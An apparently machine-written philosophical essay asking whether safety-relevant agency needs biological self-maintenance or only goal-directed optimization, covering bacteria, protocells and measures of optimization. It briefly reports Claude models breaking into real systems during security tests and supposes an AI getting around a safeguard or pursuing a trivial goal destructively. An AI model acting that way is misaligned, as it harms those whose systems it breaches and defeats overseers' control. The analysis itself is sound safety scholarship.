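# Does safety-relevant agency require self-maintenance, or only goal-directed optimization?

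## Two meanings of agency, and why safety arguments must choose

Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely be acted upon. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree widely about which things have it. Their disagreement matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because many arguments about dangerous AI rest on the assumption that some machines are agents or soon will be.

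A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims towards sugar. It responds only to whether the concentration has risen or fallen over the last few moments, and has no map of its surroundings. Its flagella, the threads that propel it, sometimes switch their direction of rotation, which makes the cell tumble and set off on a new heading. They switch less often while the concentration is rising, so the cell drifts, on average, towards richer water. The sugar feeds the reactions that rebuild the cell's membrane and proteins, including those in its flagella. A bacterium that stayed too long in a poor spot would run out of material and fall apart.

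The other case is an AI system that a company uses to write software. Given a description of the program, the system writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and revises until the tests pass. Such jobs can now be long. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes about half the time. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a figure of about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous version, released two and a half months earlier, had managed about five hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities that bear on AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's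 explanatory page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, which most real work is not. Even so, completing a day of skilled work takes a lot of steering towards a goal, and none of that steering keeps the system in existence. Technicians look after the servers, a utility supplies the power, and if the job fails, the model's files remain on the disk unchanged.

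Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that a bacterium is an agent and a software system is not. Organisms have goals of their own because they must keep making themselves, while an algorithm only works towards goals that somebody else supplied. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reach a similar conclusion about ChatGPT in *Transforming Agency*, where they call it a "library-that-talks". Writers on AI safety, however, worry about software systems, not bacteria. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. This description does not require an agent to keep itself alive.

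The split between the two camps is not entirely clean. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026), an AI safety paper, considers the agent as an optimizer but works from the agency of living beings instead. Biologists and philosophers of biology also disagree among themselves. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, the philosopher James DiFrisco objects that agency is a psychological concept with no clear meaning for life at large, and Samir Okasha suspects that the word is often a fancy synonym for flexible behaviour.

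### The standard view, and why both camps leave it

Most philosophers of action use "agency" differently from both camps. On the standard view, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which means acting for a reason. Suppose someone intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar still counts as something the person did, because it came about through the intentional act. Davidson added a causal account, in which a desire and a belief together cause the action and make it reasonable from the agent's point of view.

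The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* notes that Davidson's theory looks too demanding for organisms that seem to act without mental representations, and that Davidson himself thought beliefs and desires require language. Pacherie (2026) similarly argues in *Agency* that taking human intentional action as the model makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds. Life-based theorists therefore replace Davidson's desires with bodily needs.

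Safety writers have a more practical motive. To apply Davidson's theory to a machine, one must first establish that the machine really has beliefs, and philosophers are unlikely to settle that before the machine is in use. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, judge agency by behaviour alone. For them, a chess program shows agency when it reliably moves towards checkmate whatever the opponent does, and they see no need to suppose that it wants to win. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* still describes agency in terms of goals and beliefs, much like Davidson's desires and beliefs, but many safety writers no longer require that something inside the machine correspond to them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" here, which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals because the description predicts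 what it will do.

### Terms

A system is self-maintaining when its own activity maintains the parts and processes that make it up. A bacterium does this by rebuilding itself from what it takes in. A rock is not self-maintaining because it persists without doing anything, and a car is not because driving it doesn't repair its wear. The bacterium is also precarious, meaning that its processes would run down if it stopped acting to sustain them. Precariousness is supposed to give an organism a stake in what it does, since some outcomes let it continue living and others kill it.

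From here on, a life-based criterion means any test that makes precarious self-maintenance necessary for agency. The label is a little loose, because some versions do not require a living body. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, defines an agent as an autonomous organization that regulates its dealings with its environment by the norms of its own viability, and it allows that patterns of brain activity or social habits might form such an organization. The encyclopedia entry concludes from this account that artificial systems are not capable of even minimal agency. That may be fair to the robots of 2009, but as a claim of principle it goes further than the paper, which holds that life is sufficient for agency but not that it is necessary.

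Optimization means steering events towards an outcome, from varied starting points and in spite of disturbances. The less likely the outcome would have been without the steering, the stronger the optimization. An optimization-based criterion for agency considers only how reliably and how strongly a system does this. One way to optimize is to plan, which means comparing possible courses of action by their predicted results before taking any of them. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, plans by searching through possible sequences of moves for the one most likely to win. A bacterium can reach sugar without planning.

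Most of the trouble comes from the two camps using the term "goal-directed" differently. Grey and Segerie use it for any system that keeps steering outcomes towards a target despite obstacles, whoever chose the target. *A Matter of Time* (2026) reserves it for a self-maintaining organization that tends to preserve or restore the conditions it needs, and warns against reducing goal-directedness to a target that a designer imposes. By that definition the software system is not goal-directed, however well it works, so the two camps can agree on every observation of the system and still disagree about whether it is goal-directed.

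### Three questions that look like one

What counts as an agent is a question of classification. A biologist who wants to explain how an action can go well or badly *for the cell* has good reason to count only self-maintaining systems as agents, and no discovery about harmful machines would show that this classification was wrong.

"Safety-relevant agency" here means whatever features of a system make it possible for the system to cause harm through its own pursuit of outcomes. This excludes harm from floods, collapsing bridges and weapons in the hands of murderers. Being an agent, even by the behavioural definition, may not be enough to make such harm possible. Grey and Segerie write, "Agency itself isn't inherently risky", and locate the danger in its combination with other capacities, such as deception or the ability to tell a test from real use. *Math for AI safety* emphasises the content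 of a system's goal, observing that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb.

Self-maintenance is *necessary* for danger if every system that is dangerous in this sense has it, and *sufficient* if every system that has it is dangerous in this sense. It could also be neither and still make a dangerous system worse. Grey and Segerie give some support to that last possibility by listing autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to acquire computers and keep copies of itself running, as one of several dangerous capabilities.

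Jaeger's paper merges these questions. It starts from the claim that algorithms are not agents in the biological sense, and concludes that "unaligned autonomous AGI" running free is extremely unlikely and that people should worry about the misuse of narrow tools instead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with the general intellectual abilities of a human; "unaligned" means that its goals are not the ones people intended.) The conclusion about risk needs a further premise, that only a biological agent could do the harm in question, and a definition of agency cannot establish that premise.

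Jaeger does not rely on the definition alone, but also argues that algorithms cannot cope with ill-defined problems because they cannot work out what is relevant in a world that nobody has formalised for them. This is a claim about ability, so evidence can count against it. The growth of time horizons is some evidence against it, although METR's tasks are well specified and so do not test the ill-defined problems on which Jaeger expects machines to fail. A bigger problem for the conclusion about risk is that a system may do damage just by pursuing its task. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task among the causes.

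The reverse inference is also a mistake, because showing that a machine is dangerous does not show that anything is at stake for it.

### Four cases and two charges

Self-maintenance and strength of optimization can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Weak optimizer | Strong optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-maintaining** | Bacterium | Human being |
| **Not self-maintaining** | Thermostat | AI system on a day-long software task |

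"Weak" and "strong" are rough terms. The bacterium is good at finding sugar, but it is weak in that it can bring about few kinds of outcome and get around few kinds of obstacle. A chess engine would belong with the software system, though it is strong only at chess. *Math for AI safety* ranks a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being in order of increasing agency, which is reasonable as a first approximation. But a single scale hides a second difference between the chess engine and the human being, who can steer more of the world and also has a body that has to keep itself going.

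A life-based criterion picks out the top row of the table, and an optimization-based criterion picks out the right-hand column. Both include human beings, so human beings are a poor test for choosing between them. Until recently, the most formidable agents anyone had met were people, who both maintain themselves and plan, so we could not learn from experience which feature made them formidable. The criteria disagree about the bacterium and the software system, each of which has only one of these features.

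Life-based criteria face two objections when used as guides to danger. They are too restrictive if the software system, or a more capable successor, can do serious harm by pursuing a task. In that case self-maintenance is not necessary for danger, and screening for it would miss the system. They are also too liberal if the bacterium, which meets them, poses no threat of the kind that concerns safety researchers, because then self-maintenance is not sufficient for danger either.

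A criterion can be both too narrow and too broad, because the two faults concern different cases. Suppose a forager takes a red cap as the mark of a poisonous mushroom. The forager will keep the death cap, which is greenish and deadly, and throw away edible red russulas. If the rule were loosened to catch the death cap, the forager would still throw away the russulas.

The two charges apply to some life-based theorists more than others. Only those who treat the test as sufficient for agency have to defend counting the bacterium as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues treat their conditions as both necessary and sufficient, and the bacterium is the only one of their paper's five sample cases that qualifies. The other cases include a gas in a container and a kitten warmed by its mother. *A Matter of Time* is stricter and holds that a system may maintain itself and be goal-directed without yet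 being an agent in the full sense. A theorist who never offered the criterion as a guide to danger could accept both charges without changing position, but Jaeger cannot, because he has drawn a conclusion about risk.

Clearing a dangerous machine is a worse fault in a safety test than flagging bacteria. Flagging bacteria wastes some attention, but the test's only purpose is to identify dangerous systems.

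## How self-maintenance is said to give a system goals of its own

Life-based theorists wanted to explain how anything made only of matter can succeed or fail, not to build a safety test. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, and a slow clock fails only by the standard of people who want to know the time. But when a cell takes in too much water and bursts, these theorists hold that it has failed by a standard of its own, which would apply even if nobody had ever looked at a cell.

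Several authors contributed parts of this argument. It starts with systems that decay unless they do something to prevent it. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for these systems, which gives them norms that no observer assigned. According to the argument, when the systems use those norms to regulate their interactions with their surroundings, they are acting.

### From decay to action

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, begins with the different ways things last. A rock or a planetary system is held together by forces between its parts and lasts until something breaks it up. A hurricane lasts only while energy and matter flow through it. Physicists call such a pattern a dissipative structure, and say that it exists far from equilibrium, because it would run down to a uniform state if the flow stopped. Bénard cells are a simpler example, and appear when someone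 heats a shallow layer of liquid from below. Past a certain point, the liquid begins to circulate in regular rolling cells, which carry heat upwards faster than still liquid would. The molecules create this pattern through their own motion, and the pattern then channels that motion, so in a thin sense it keeps itself going.

Barandiaran does not count a tornado as an agent, even though it can do damage, because it depends on weather it cannot control and disappears when that weather changes. It also has no distinct parts doing different jobs. Chemistry makes such parts possible, since molecules of different shapes react differently and some speed up the reactions that produce them. His example of a system with such parts is a protocell, a simple precursor of the living cell, with three reactions. Substance A turns into B and waste. B turns into C and a membrane molecule. C combines with food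 from outside to make two units of A, so each cycle yields more A than it used. The membrane molecules assemble into a shell that holds the rest together. If the food or any one of the reactions is missing, the whole process stops. In the early 1970s, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of organization autopoiesis, meaning a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary.

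In the 1960s, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that metabolism gives organisms a goal of their own. A cell constantly replaces its material, so only its organization persists, and only because the cell stays active. In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." He also wrote that an organism's identity, unlike an artifact's, is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". A heap of gears counts as one clock because people treat it as one, and people can do that only if they already have identities themselves.

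Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress shows that something must be marked off without an observer's help, but not that every agent must be. People could draw a machine's boundaries, and the regress would still stop at the people.

The protocell's reactions have to run at suitable rates. If B yields membrane molecules too slowly, the shell wears out. If the shell lets food in too fast, the cell bursts, and if it lets food in too slowly, the cycle runs down. Barandiaran calls these requirements norms, because each part relies on the others working in a certain way and no law of nature guarantees that they will. Maturana never accepted this step, holding that purposes belonged to an observer's description of the organism. Varela accepted it late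 in life, in a paper with Andreas Weber published in 2002.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added adaptivity to the argument because self-production alone gives no basis for saying that a living cell is doing badly. A network that only produces itself is either still going or has stopped. Adaptivity is the capacity to detect a drift towards the limits within which the system can go on existing (its viability conditions) and to reverse the drift before it is fatal. On his account, an action starts when the system senses such a drift and ends when the system has reversed it and switched off its response.

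Stuart Kauffman linked self-maintenance to physical work. Burning fuel moves a car only because a cylinder confines the hot gas and makes it push a piston; otherwise the energy would just spread out as heat. Engineers make the cylinder, but a cell spends part of the energy it releases on building its own constraints, such as membranes and enzymes, which channel the next release. In 2000, Kauffman described agents as systems able to act on their own behalf. The same year, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno required the system to use this capacity to control conditions at its own boundary, and gave pumping ions across a membrane as one of the simplest cases. A tornado releases vastly more energy than a cell, but doesn't use it to build anything that would maintain the weather conditions it needs.

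### Three conditions, five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues gathered these ideas into three conditions. *Individuality* means the system marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity. *Interactional asymmetry* means the system is a source of its interaction with those surroundings and does not merely undergo it. *Normativity* means the system regulates that interaction by a norm that its own organization generates. They applied the conditions to five cases.

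| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: only the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No: water crosses the membrane unaided | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes: the movement starts in the body | No: the movement answers to no norm | No |
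| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No: the mother drives the interaction | Yes: its temperature stays within viable limits | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues define agency for a particular coupling, their word for the mutual influence between a system and its surroundings. On this definition, a person with Parkinson's disease is still an agent when reaching for a cup, though not when the hand shakes. Likewise, the kitten would be acting if it crawled towards the warmth.

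Asymmetry gave them the most trouble. Physical influence runs both ways, since the cell changes the water around it and the water changes the cell. One way to find the actor is to ask which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird takes almost all of its energy from the wind. Another is to look for statistical evidence that changes in one side precede and predict changes in the other. That fails for cliffs. Someone who dives into the sea and someone who falls in move in nearly the same way, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on a weaker idea, that an agent can change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

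```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S),   where p belongs to Q
```

S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. In the first two equations, each changes at a rate that depends on both, so neither has priority. Q stands for all the conditions that govern the interaction, and p for those that the system can change. In the third equation, the state of the system changes p over some limited period T. There is no matching equation in which E changes p. For example, a diver's leg muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to free fall, and from then on gravity causes nearly all the motion. The same push a few metres back from the edge would produce only a hop, because the outcome also depends on the parts of Q that the diver does not control.

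Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often decides what to treat as a condition of the interaction and what to treat as another variable. If p becomes a variable with its own rate of change, the third equation starts to look like the first two. They answer that some constraints are hard to rewrite this way, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge. But the aim was to find agents without relying on an observer, and the line between an action and a mere event still depends partly on the modeller's choices. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves say that a more principled account would be highly desirable.

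### The definition worked through on a protocell

The three conditions describe an agent, and the full definition is meant to specify what kind of organization would meet them. A system is an agent for a particular coupling if and only if it is an open autonomous system and modulates that coupling adaptively. Each half of the definition has several clauses, and a protocell that pumps ions is a simple enough example to check against all of them.

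Suppose the protocell has the three reactions described above and sits in salty water. Ions leak in, water follows them by osmosis, and the shell swells. A pump in the membrane uses energy from the cell's reactions to push ions back out, and works harder as more accumulate.

To be autonomous, a system must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. In the protocell, the reaction that consumes B needs another reaction to supply it, and it produces the membrane molecules that hold the rest together. The pump needs the energy that the reactions release, and the reactions need the pump to keep the membrane from bursting, because they would not continue for long without it. This requirement also determines the system's boundary. The pump is inside, but whatever delivers food to the pond is outside because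 it does not depend on the cell, even though the cell depends on it.

The next clause defines the environment as the outside processes that affect the system and that the system affects in return. For a cell, these include the drift of food and ions near the membrane, because the cell uses up the food and expels the ions. A further clause requires the system to depend on conditions that it specifies itself and that in turn depend on the environment. One such condition is that the concentration of ions inside the cell stays below a certain limit. The strength of the membrane helps set this limit, so a tougher cell would have a higher one, while the saltiness of the water outside affects whether the cell stays below it. The limit is a norm in the relevant sense because it follows from how the cell is built and the cell can fail to stay within it.

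The other half of the definition concerns action. A system modulates the coupling when it alters the constraints on it in a way that depends on the system's own state. When ions build up, the pump's rate (p in the equations) rises, so what is going on inside the cell changes how fast ions cross the membrane. The alteration is adaptive if it helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system, as it does here by keeping the cell whole. Osmosis alone might by luck have left the cell with the same concentration, but that would not count as modulation because the cell would not have altered the constraints.

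If the protocell's pump ran at a constant rate, it could keep the cell alive, but the protocell would not count as an agent because it would not be modulating anything. The case is harder if the pump has its own ion detector and follows a fixed rule, whatever happens in the rest of the cell. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues require the regulation to involve the system as a whole, because a part with a fixed rule acts on the system much as an outside constraint would. Yet they leave open whether reflexes qualify, which work in roughly that way and can save an animal's life. The protocell's original pump probably meets the requirement, because its speed also depends on how much energy the whole network supplies, but the definition does not specify how much involvement is enough.

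### Whether the system has to be alive

Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno hold a stricter view, that autonomy belongs to metabolism. This view is attractive because metabolism produces the parts that do the acting, and those parts fall apart if it stops. A robot whose battery runs down, by contrast, stays intact and can be recharged.

Barandiaran and colleagues disagree with them here. They count life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, so loops of sensing and moving can qualify too. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the three conditions do not include being alive. She argues that this approach, unlike theories based on intention, can establish agency in groups and in combinations of people and machines.

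The wider view also accounts for the many things animals do that have little to do with staying alive. The chapter *Sensorimotor agency* cites such behavior to argue that agency cannot rest on biological well-being alone. It proposes that a sensorimotor agent consists of the acts it performs. The agent's ways of sensing and moving are precarious, because each would fade without use, but they stabilize one another. For instance, a violinist's bowing stays reliable because she plays, and she keeps playing partly because her bowing is reliable.

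Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a computer model of the idea. As a simulated robot moves about, its controller records what the robot senses and how its motors are changing. When the robot returns to a similar situation, the records push its motors to do what they did before. Records fade, but revisiting them strengthens them. A pattern of behaviour therefore survives only if it leads the robot back into situations where the robot will repeat it. For example, a habit of circling a lamp would die out if someone took the lamp away.

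In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) then applied the 2009 definition to a robot with this kind of controller. He argued that certain structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. The candidate for agency is the pattern of behaviour, not the robot, whose simulated body needs no upkeep.

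A strict theorist can object that the fragility in this model isn't real. The records fade only because a programmer wrote a rule for it, and if the rule were deleted, a habit would last without doing anything. The wider camp can fairly answer that connections in a brain also fade at rates the animal did not choose, and its habits are still fragile. But anyone who gives this answer can no longer exclude a system merely because it is software. They have to check whether it contains processes that keep one another going.

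In his 2025 restatement, Barandiaran keeps the wider view but builds up from metabolism. He counts protocells, bacteria and plants as agents, though far from having genuine intentions. He does not start from human-made machines because they need people to design them and keep them in existence. The 2009 paper deliberately defined asymmetry in terms weaker than causation, but he now calls the condition "causal asymmetry" and argues that the organization as a whole is a cause. He compares it to a sieve. The size of the holes explains which grains of flour get through, and tracing each grain would add little. Similarly, a cell's organization selects which small fluctuations grow into a movement, although, unlike a sieve, it is made of the things it sifts.

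To explain what makes the movement goal-directed, Barandiaran borrows a test from the philosopher Denis Walsh: behaviour is goal-directed if the means change to suit the circumstances while the goal stays the same. Bacteria pass this test, but so does a chess program, which changes its moves as its opponent does and still heads for checkmate. The test alone therefore doesn't favour living things. Barandiaran excludes the chess program by further claiming that, in a cell, a self-producing organization ties the means to the goal.

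### Why lasting should count as a goal

The argument is weakest where it moves from "the cell will not last unless it expels ions" to "the cell ought to expel ions". A candle flame helps to keep itself alight, because its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it. It also needs oxygen, so it goes out under an upturned glass, but few people would say that going out is bad for the flame. It is not obvious why the conditions for lasting should be norms for a cell if they are not norms for a flame.

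Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity suggests one answer, which is that the cell changes what it is doing when oxygen runs short and the flame does not. This difference is real, but it may create a problem for life-based theories. If a condition becomes a norm because the system responds to threats, then regulation creates the norm rather than precariousness, and many systems regulate things without being precarious.

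Defenders reply that regulation alone does not determine what the regulation is *for*. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, give the example of Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines that seem goal-directed because of how an observer interprets them, not because of any model inside them. To find a goal that does not depend on the observer, they look for a mismatch within the system between the state its organization anticipates and the state that occurs. This mismatch triggers correction. *E. coli*, for example, responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing its genes for respiration, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. Horibe and Suzuki grant that artificial neural networks also form internal variables that steer their own operation, but they do not credit such networks with goals of their own, because people assigned the objective.

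The origin of an objective is a poor basis for drawing that line. Evolution built the connection between warmth and a later loss of oxygen into bacteria, and Horibe and Suzuki note that bacteria can evolve to weaken it when the correlation in their environment reverses. If a norm that came from outside couldn't be a system's own, many of the bacterium's norms wouldn't be its own. A better test is what supports the norm now. The protocell's limit on ions holds because of how the cell is built, regardless of who or what built it. The 2009 definition fits this test, since it has no condition about a system's history and Barandiaran and colleagues look forward to the synthesis of artificial agents. They exclude a system that only optimizes a function fixed from outside, but the reason can be that nothing in the system's organization depends on the result. An engineer could then give a machine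 norms of its own by building one that really maintained itself.

Jonas gives a more fundamental answer to the flame. An organism consists of the activity that keeps it in existence, so existing is not one aim among others for it. Its parts are also there because of what they do. The protocell contains B today because earlier molecules of B helped keep the cycle going, so B has a function that does not depend on anyone's interests.

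This supports the modest conclusion that a self-maintaining system has a standard of success and failure that is a fact about its organization. That may be all a biologist needs to tell working from malfunctioning, but it does not establish that anything matters to the cell. "The cell must expel ions" is short for "the cell must expel ions if it is to last", and the chemistry gives no reason to drop the condition. Defenders can fairly say that they never meant a moral "ought", but some of their language suggests more than the modest conclusion. Barandiaran and colleagues write that an agent must "benefit" or "suffer" from the consequences of its actions, though they put both words in quotation marks. They also use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple systems, while noting that a norm is usually a limit to respect and a goal a particular state to reach. The ceiling on ions is a limit,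 and showing that the cell pursues an outcome takes a further step, which is easy to overlook when the two words are used interchangeably.

### Dying for offspring, and other ends

Pacific salmon stop eating, swim up a river, spawn and die. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies too. A biologist would call the salmon that spawned and died a success, but if an animal's norms come from its own continued existence, both the salmon and the bee look like failures.

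The definition can be applied to the colony instead of the individual bee. Barandiaran and colleagues expect agents to contain several levels of self-maintenance, including social ones, and a colony replaces its members and repairs its nest. The sting can serve the colony's norms at the bee's expense. Salmon are harder to explain this way because the parents die before their eggs hatch, and a line of descent is not a network of processes that sustain one another and jointly regulate their surroundings.

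The definition can partly account for the salmon, because an adaptive change has to maintain only "some of the processes" that make up the system and need not prolong the life of the whole. The salmon regulates its breathing and balance all the way up the river, so it is plainly an agent. But this regulation does not explain why it swims up the river rather than back to the sea.

For human beings, defenders can appeal to norms above the level of metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms embodied in psychological and cultural forms of life, and add that a system can respond to a tension or imbalance as well as to a direct threat. On this view, a hunger striker maintains a political identity while harming their body. Someone who spends every evening on chess problems maintains habits that would otherwise lapse, and feels uneasy when kept from them.

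This account works well for lasting commitments but badly for wishes that end once they are satisfied. Suppose someone wants to see one total eclipse, sees it, and never thinks about eclipses again. Seeing it did not sustain the wish. A defender could say that seeing the eclipse served some wider pattern, such as a life of curiosity. But if defenders can always appeal to a wider pattern, the claim that goals come from self-maintenance no longer rules anything out.

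The most defensible reply is that not every goal has to serve survival. Self-maintenance makes something an agent, and an agent can then take up goals that have nothing to do with its survival or that even destroy it. The salmon, for example, maintained itself for years before it spawned. This reply also covers the bee, the hunger striker and the eclipse-watcher, but it leaves a gap in the original argument, which explained why a goal was the system's own by pointing to what the system needed in order to last. Spawning and seeing an eclipse can't be explained that way, so something else must make them goals. The obvious candidate is the way the animal or person steers towards them and finds another route when the first is blocked. A system that steered in this way but had never maintained itself would still fail the life-based definition, but defenders of that definition could no longer say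 it failed because every goal must serve survival.

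## How optimization accounts identify and measure goal pursuit

Safety writers begin with the ability that the life-based account needed for the salmon, finding another route to a target when something blocks the first. They define agency by such behavior because the harm they worry about comes from it. Suppose an intruder keeps getting back into a hospital's network after the technicians shut it out. The patients are in the same danger whether the intruder is a person or a program. To stop it, the technicians need to know what it is after and how it will respond to the next barrier, and they can study both without knowing what it is made of.

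Dovetail, a small group that researches agent theory, attributes the danger of powerful AI to its ability to strongly optimize its environment (*Defining optimization*). According to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a system that competently pursues a goal may keep pursuing it in situations its designers never anticipated. Dovetail also acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Existing proposals measure different things, and the same system can score high on one and low on another.

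### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure a system by how small a target it hits. First rank every possible outcome by the system's preferences. Then see which outcome occurred, and work out what share of all the outcomes are at least as good. The optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

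```
bits = −log2(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)
```

If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one that occurred, the system has exerted 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Each additional bit halves that fraction. If someone tosses three coins and wants heads, three heads counts as 3 bits, because it is one of eight possible results. Two heads counts as only 1 bit, because four of the eight results have at least two heads.

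Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system did nothing or took some standard action. By this measure, a machine whose goal is for the sun to rise tomorrow scores zero when that happens, because the sun would have risen anyway.

Measuring optimization in bits can give a very destructive system a low score. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a structure around a star to power an endless search for evidence that the coin survived. It scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin would have failed to land heads about half the time anyway. The score covers only the outcomes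 the system ranks, so it leaves out the damage the AI does along the way. Bits therefore measure how narrow the target is, and a safety analyst would need a separate measure of how much else the system disrupts to hit it.

Bits do not measure difficulty or intelligence either. Another reader considered strings of ten million binary digits. Only two of them alternate between 0 and 1 throughout, so producing one scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so a song scores fewer bits even though it is much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy only because people see the solution at once, and that it would be the harder problem for anyone who had to test strings blindly. He also said that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in a single domain. A third reader pointed out that a fool who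 knows the password to an enormous abandoned bank account could bring about things that Einstein could not. Ignoring intelligence is arguably an advantage in a measure of danger, since the harm that money can do doesn't depend on how clever its owner is.

A more serious problem is that we can't tell from the result alone whether someone steered towards it or was lucky. Someone who wins a raffle with 1,024 tickets has also hit a target of 10 bits.

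### What happens when someone interferes

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a definition of an optimizing system that uses disturbances to separate steering from luck. Such a system tends to move from any of a wide range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on, so for a house under construction it is the builders together with the bricks. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again. A satellite is not an optimizing system with respect to its orbit, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit.

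His main example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It looks for the value of x that makes a quantity y as small as possible, and it does this by repeatedly moving x a little way downhill:

```
y     = (x² − 2)²
slope = 4x(x² − 2)
new x = x − 0.05 × slope
```

The smallest possible y is zero, when x² equals 2. Starting from a guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the new estimate is 1.2. The next estimates are 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413, approaching the true value of about 1.414. If someone changes the estimate in the computer's memory to 1.6 halfway through, the slope there is positive, so the next step lowers the estimate to 1.421 and the program still arrives at the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote a number it was using.

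Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, which is too broad if the step size is fixed. With steps of 0.05 times the slope, any starting estimate between 0 and about 2.6 leads to the square root of two. A starting estimate of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, where y is also zero, and one of 10 makes the program produce larger and larger numbers. This doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint holds that every basin has an edge.

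He describes optimizing systems by three properties. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how far one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. The square-root program is highly dual, because its estimate can survive almost any small change, while a single altered digit in its code might stop it working. A tree has no separate part that does the growing. *Retargetability* is how easily a very small change can give the system a new target without making it worse at reaching targets. If someone replaces the 2 in the program with a 3, it finds the square root of three equally well. A ball rolling into a valley is harder to retarget, because changing where it comes to rest would take a great deal of digging.

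Retargetability matters to safety because it separates competence from the choice of target. In Flint's example, a robot moves a vase to a certain place, and changing a few memory registers would change the destination. The robot would then apply the same skill to the new target, whether its owner or a thief chose that target or a programming error produced it.

Flint's definition fits gradual processes best. A program that solved x² = 2 by algebra would give the same answer in one step, with no running estimate to disturb. The same difficulty arises for an AI system that writes a complete plan in one go. Considering the whole system, as Flint does, offers a way around this, because the plan and the people or machines carrying it out may together still recover from setbacks.

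### What planning adds

Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, treats optimization as a general phenomenon that includes a ball rolling into a valley, and agents as a special kind of optimizer that chooses among actions. Dovetail considers agents especially dangerous because they are "trying" to bring about the changes they cause. For a machine, "trying" can mean planning with a model of the world.

The square-root program has no such model and uses only the slope at its current estimate. If that estimate were exactly 0, the slope would also be 0 and the program would stay there forever, although y is 4 at that point and is lower on both sides. A planner with a model of the whole curve could compare points it had never visited and accept a step that brought no immediate gain. An AI agent with a model of its surroundings could likewise take a server offline to repair it, or get around a safeguard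 before anyone had switched it on.

A system that keeps succeeding when its environment changes probably needs something like a model. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat increases the output, which cools the room further. To keep reaching the right temperature after such rewirings, a system would have to track what each mechanism does.

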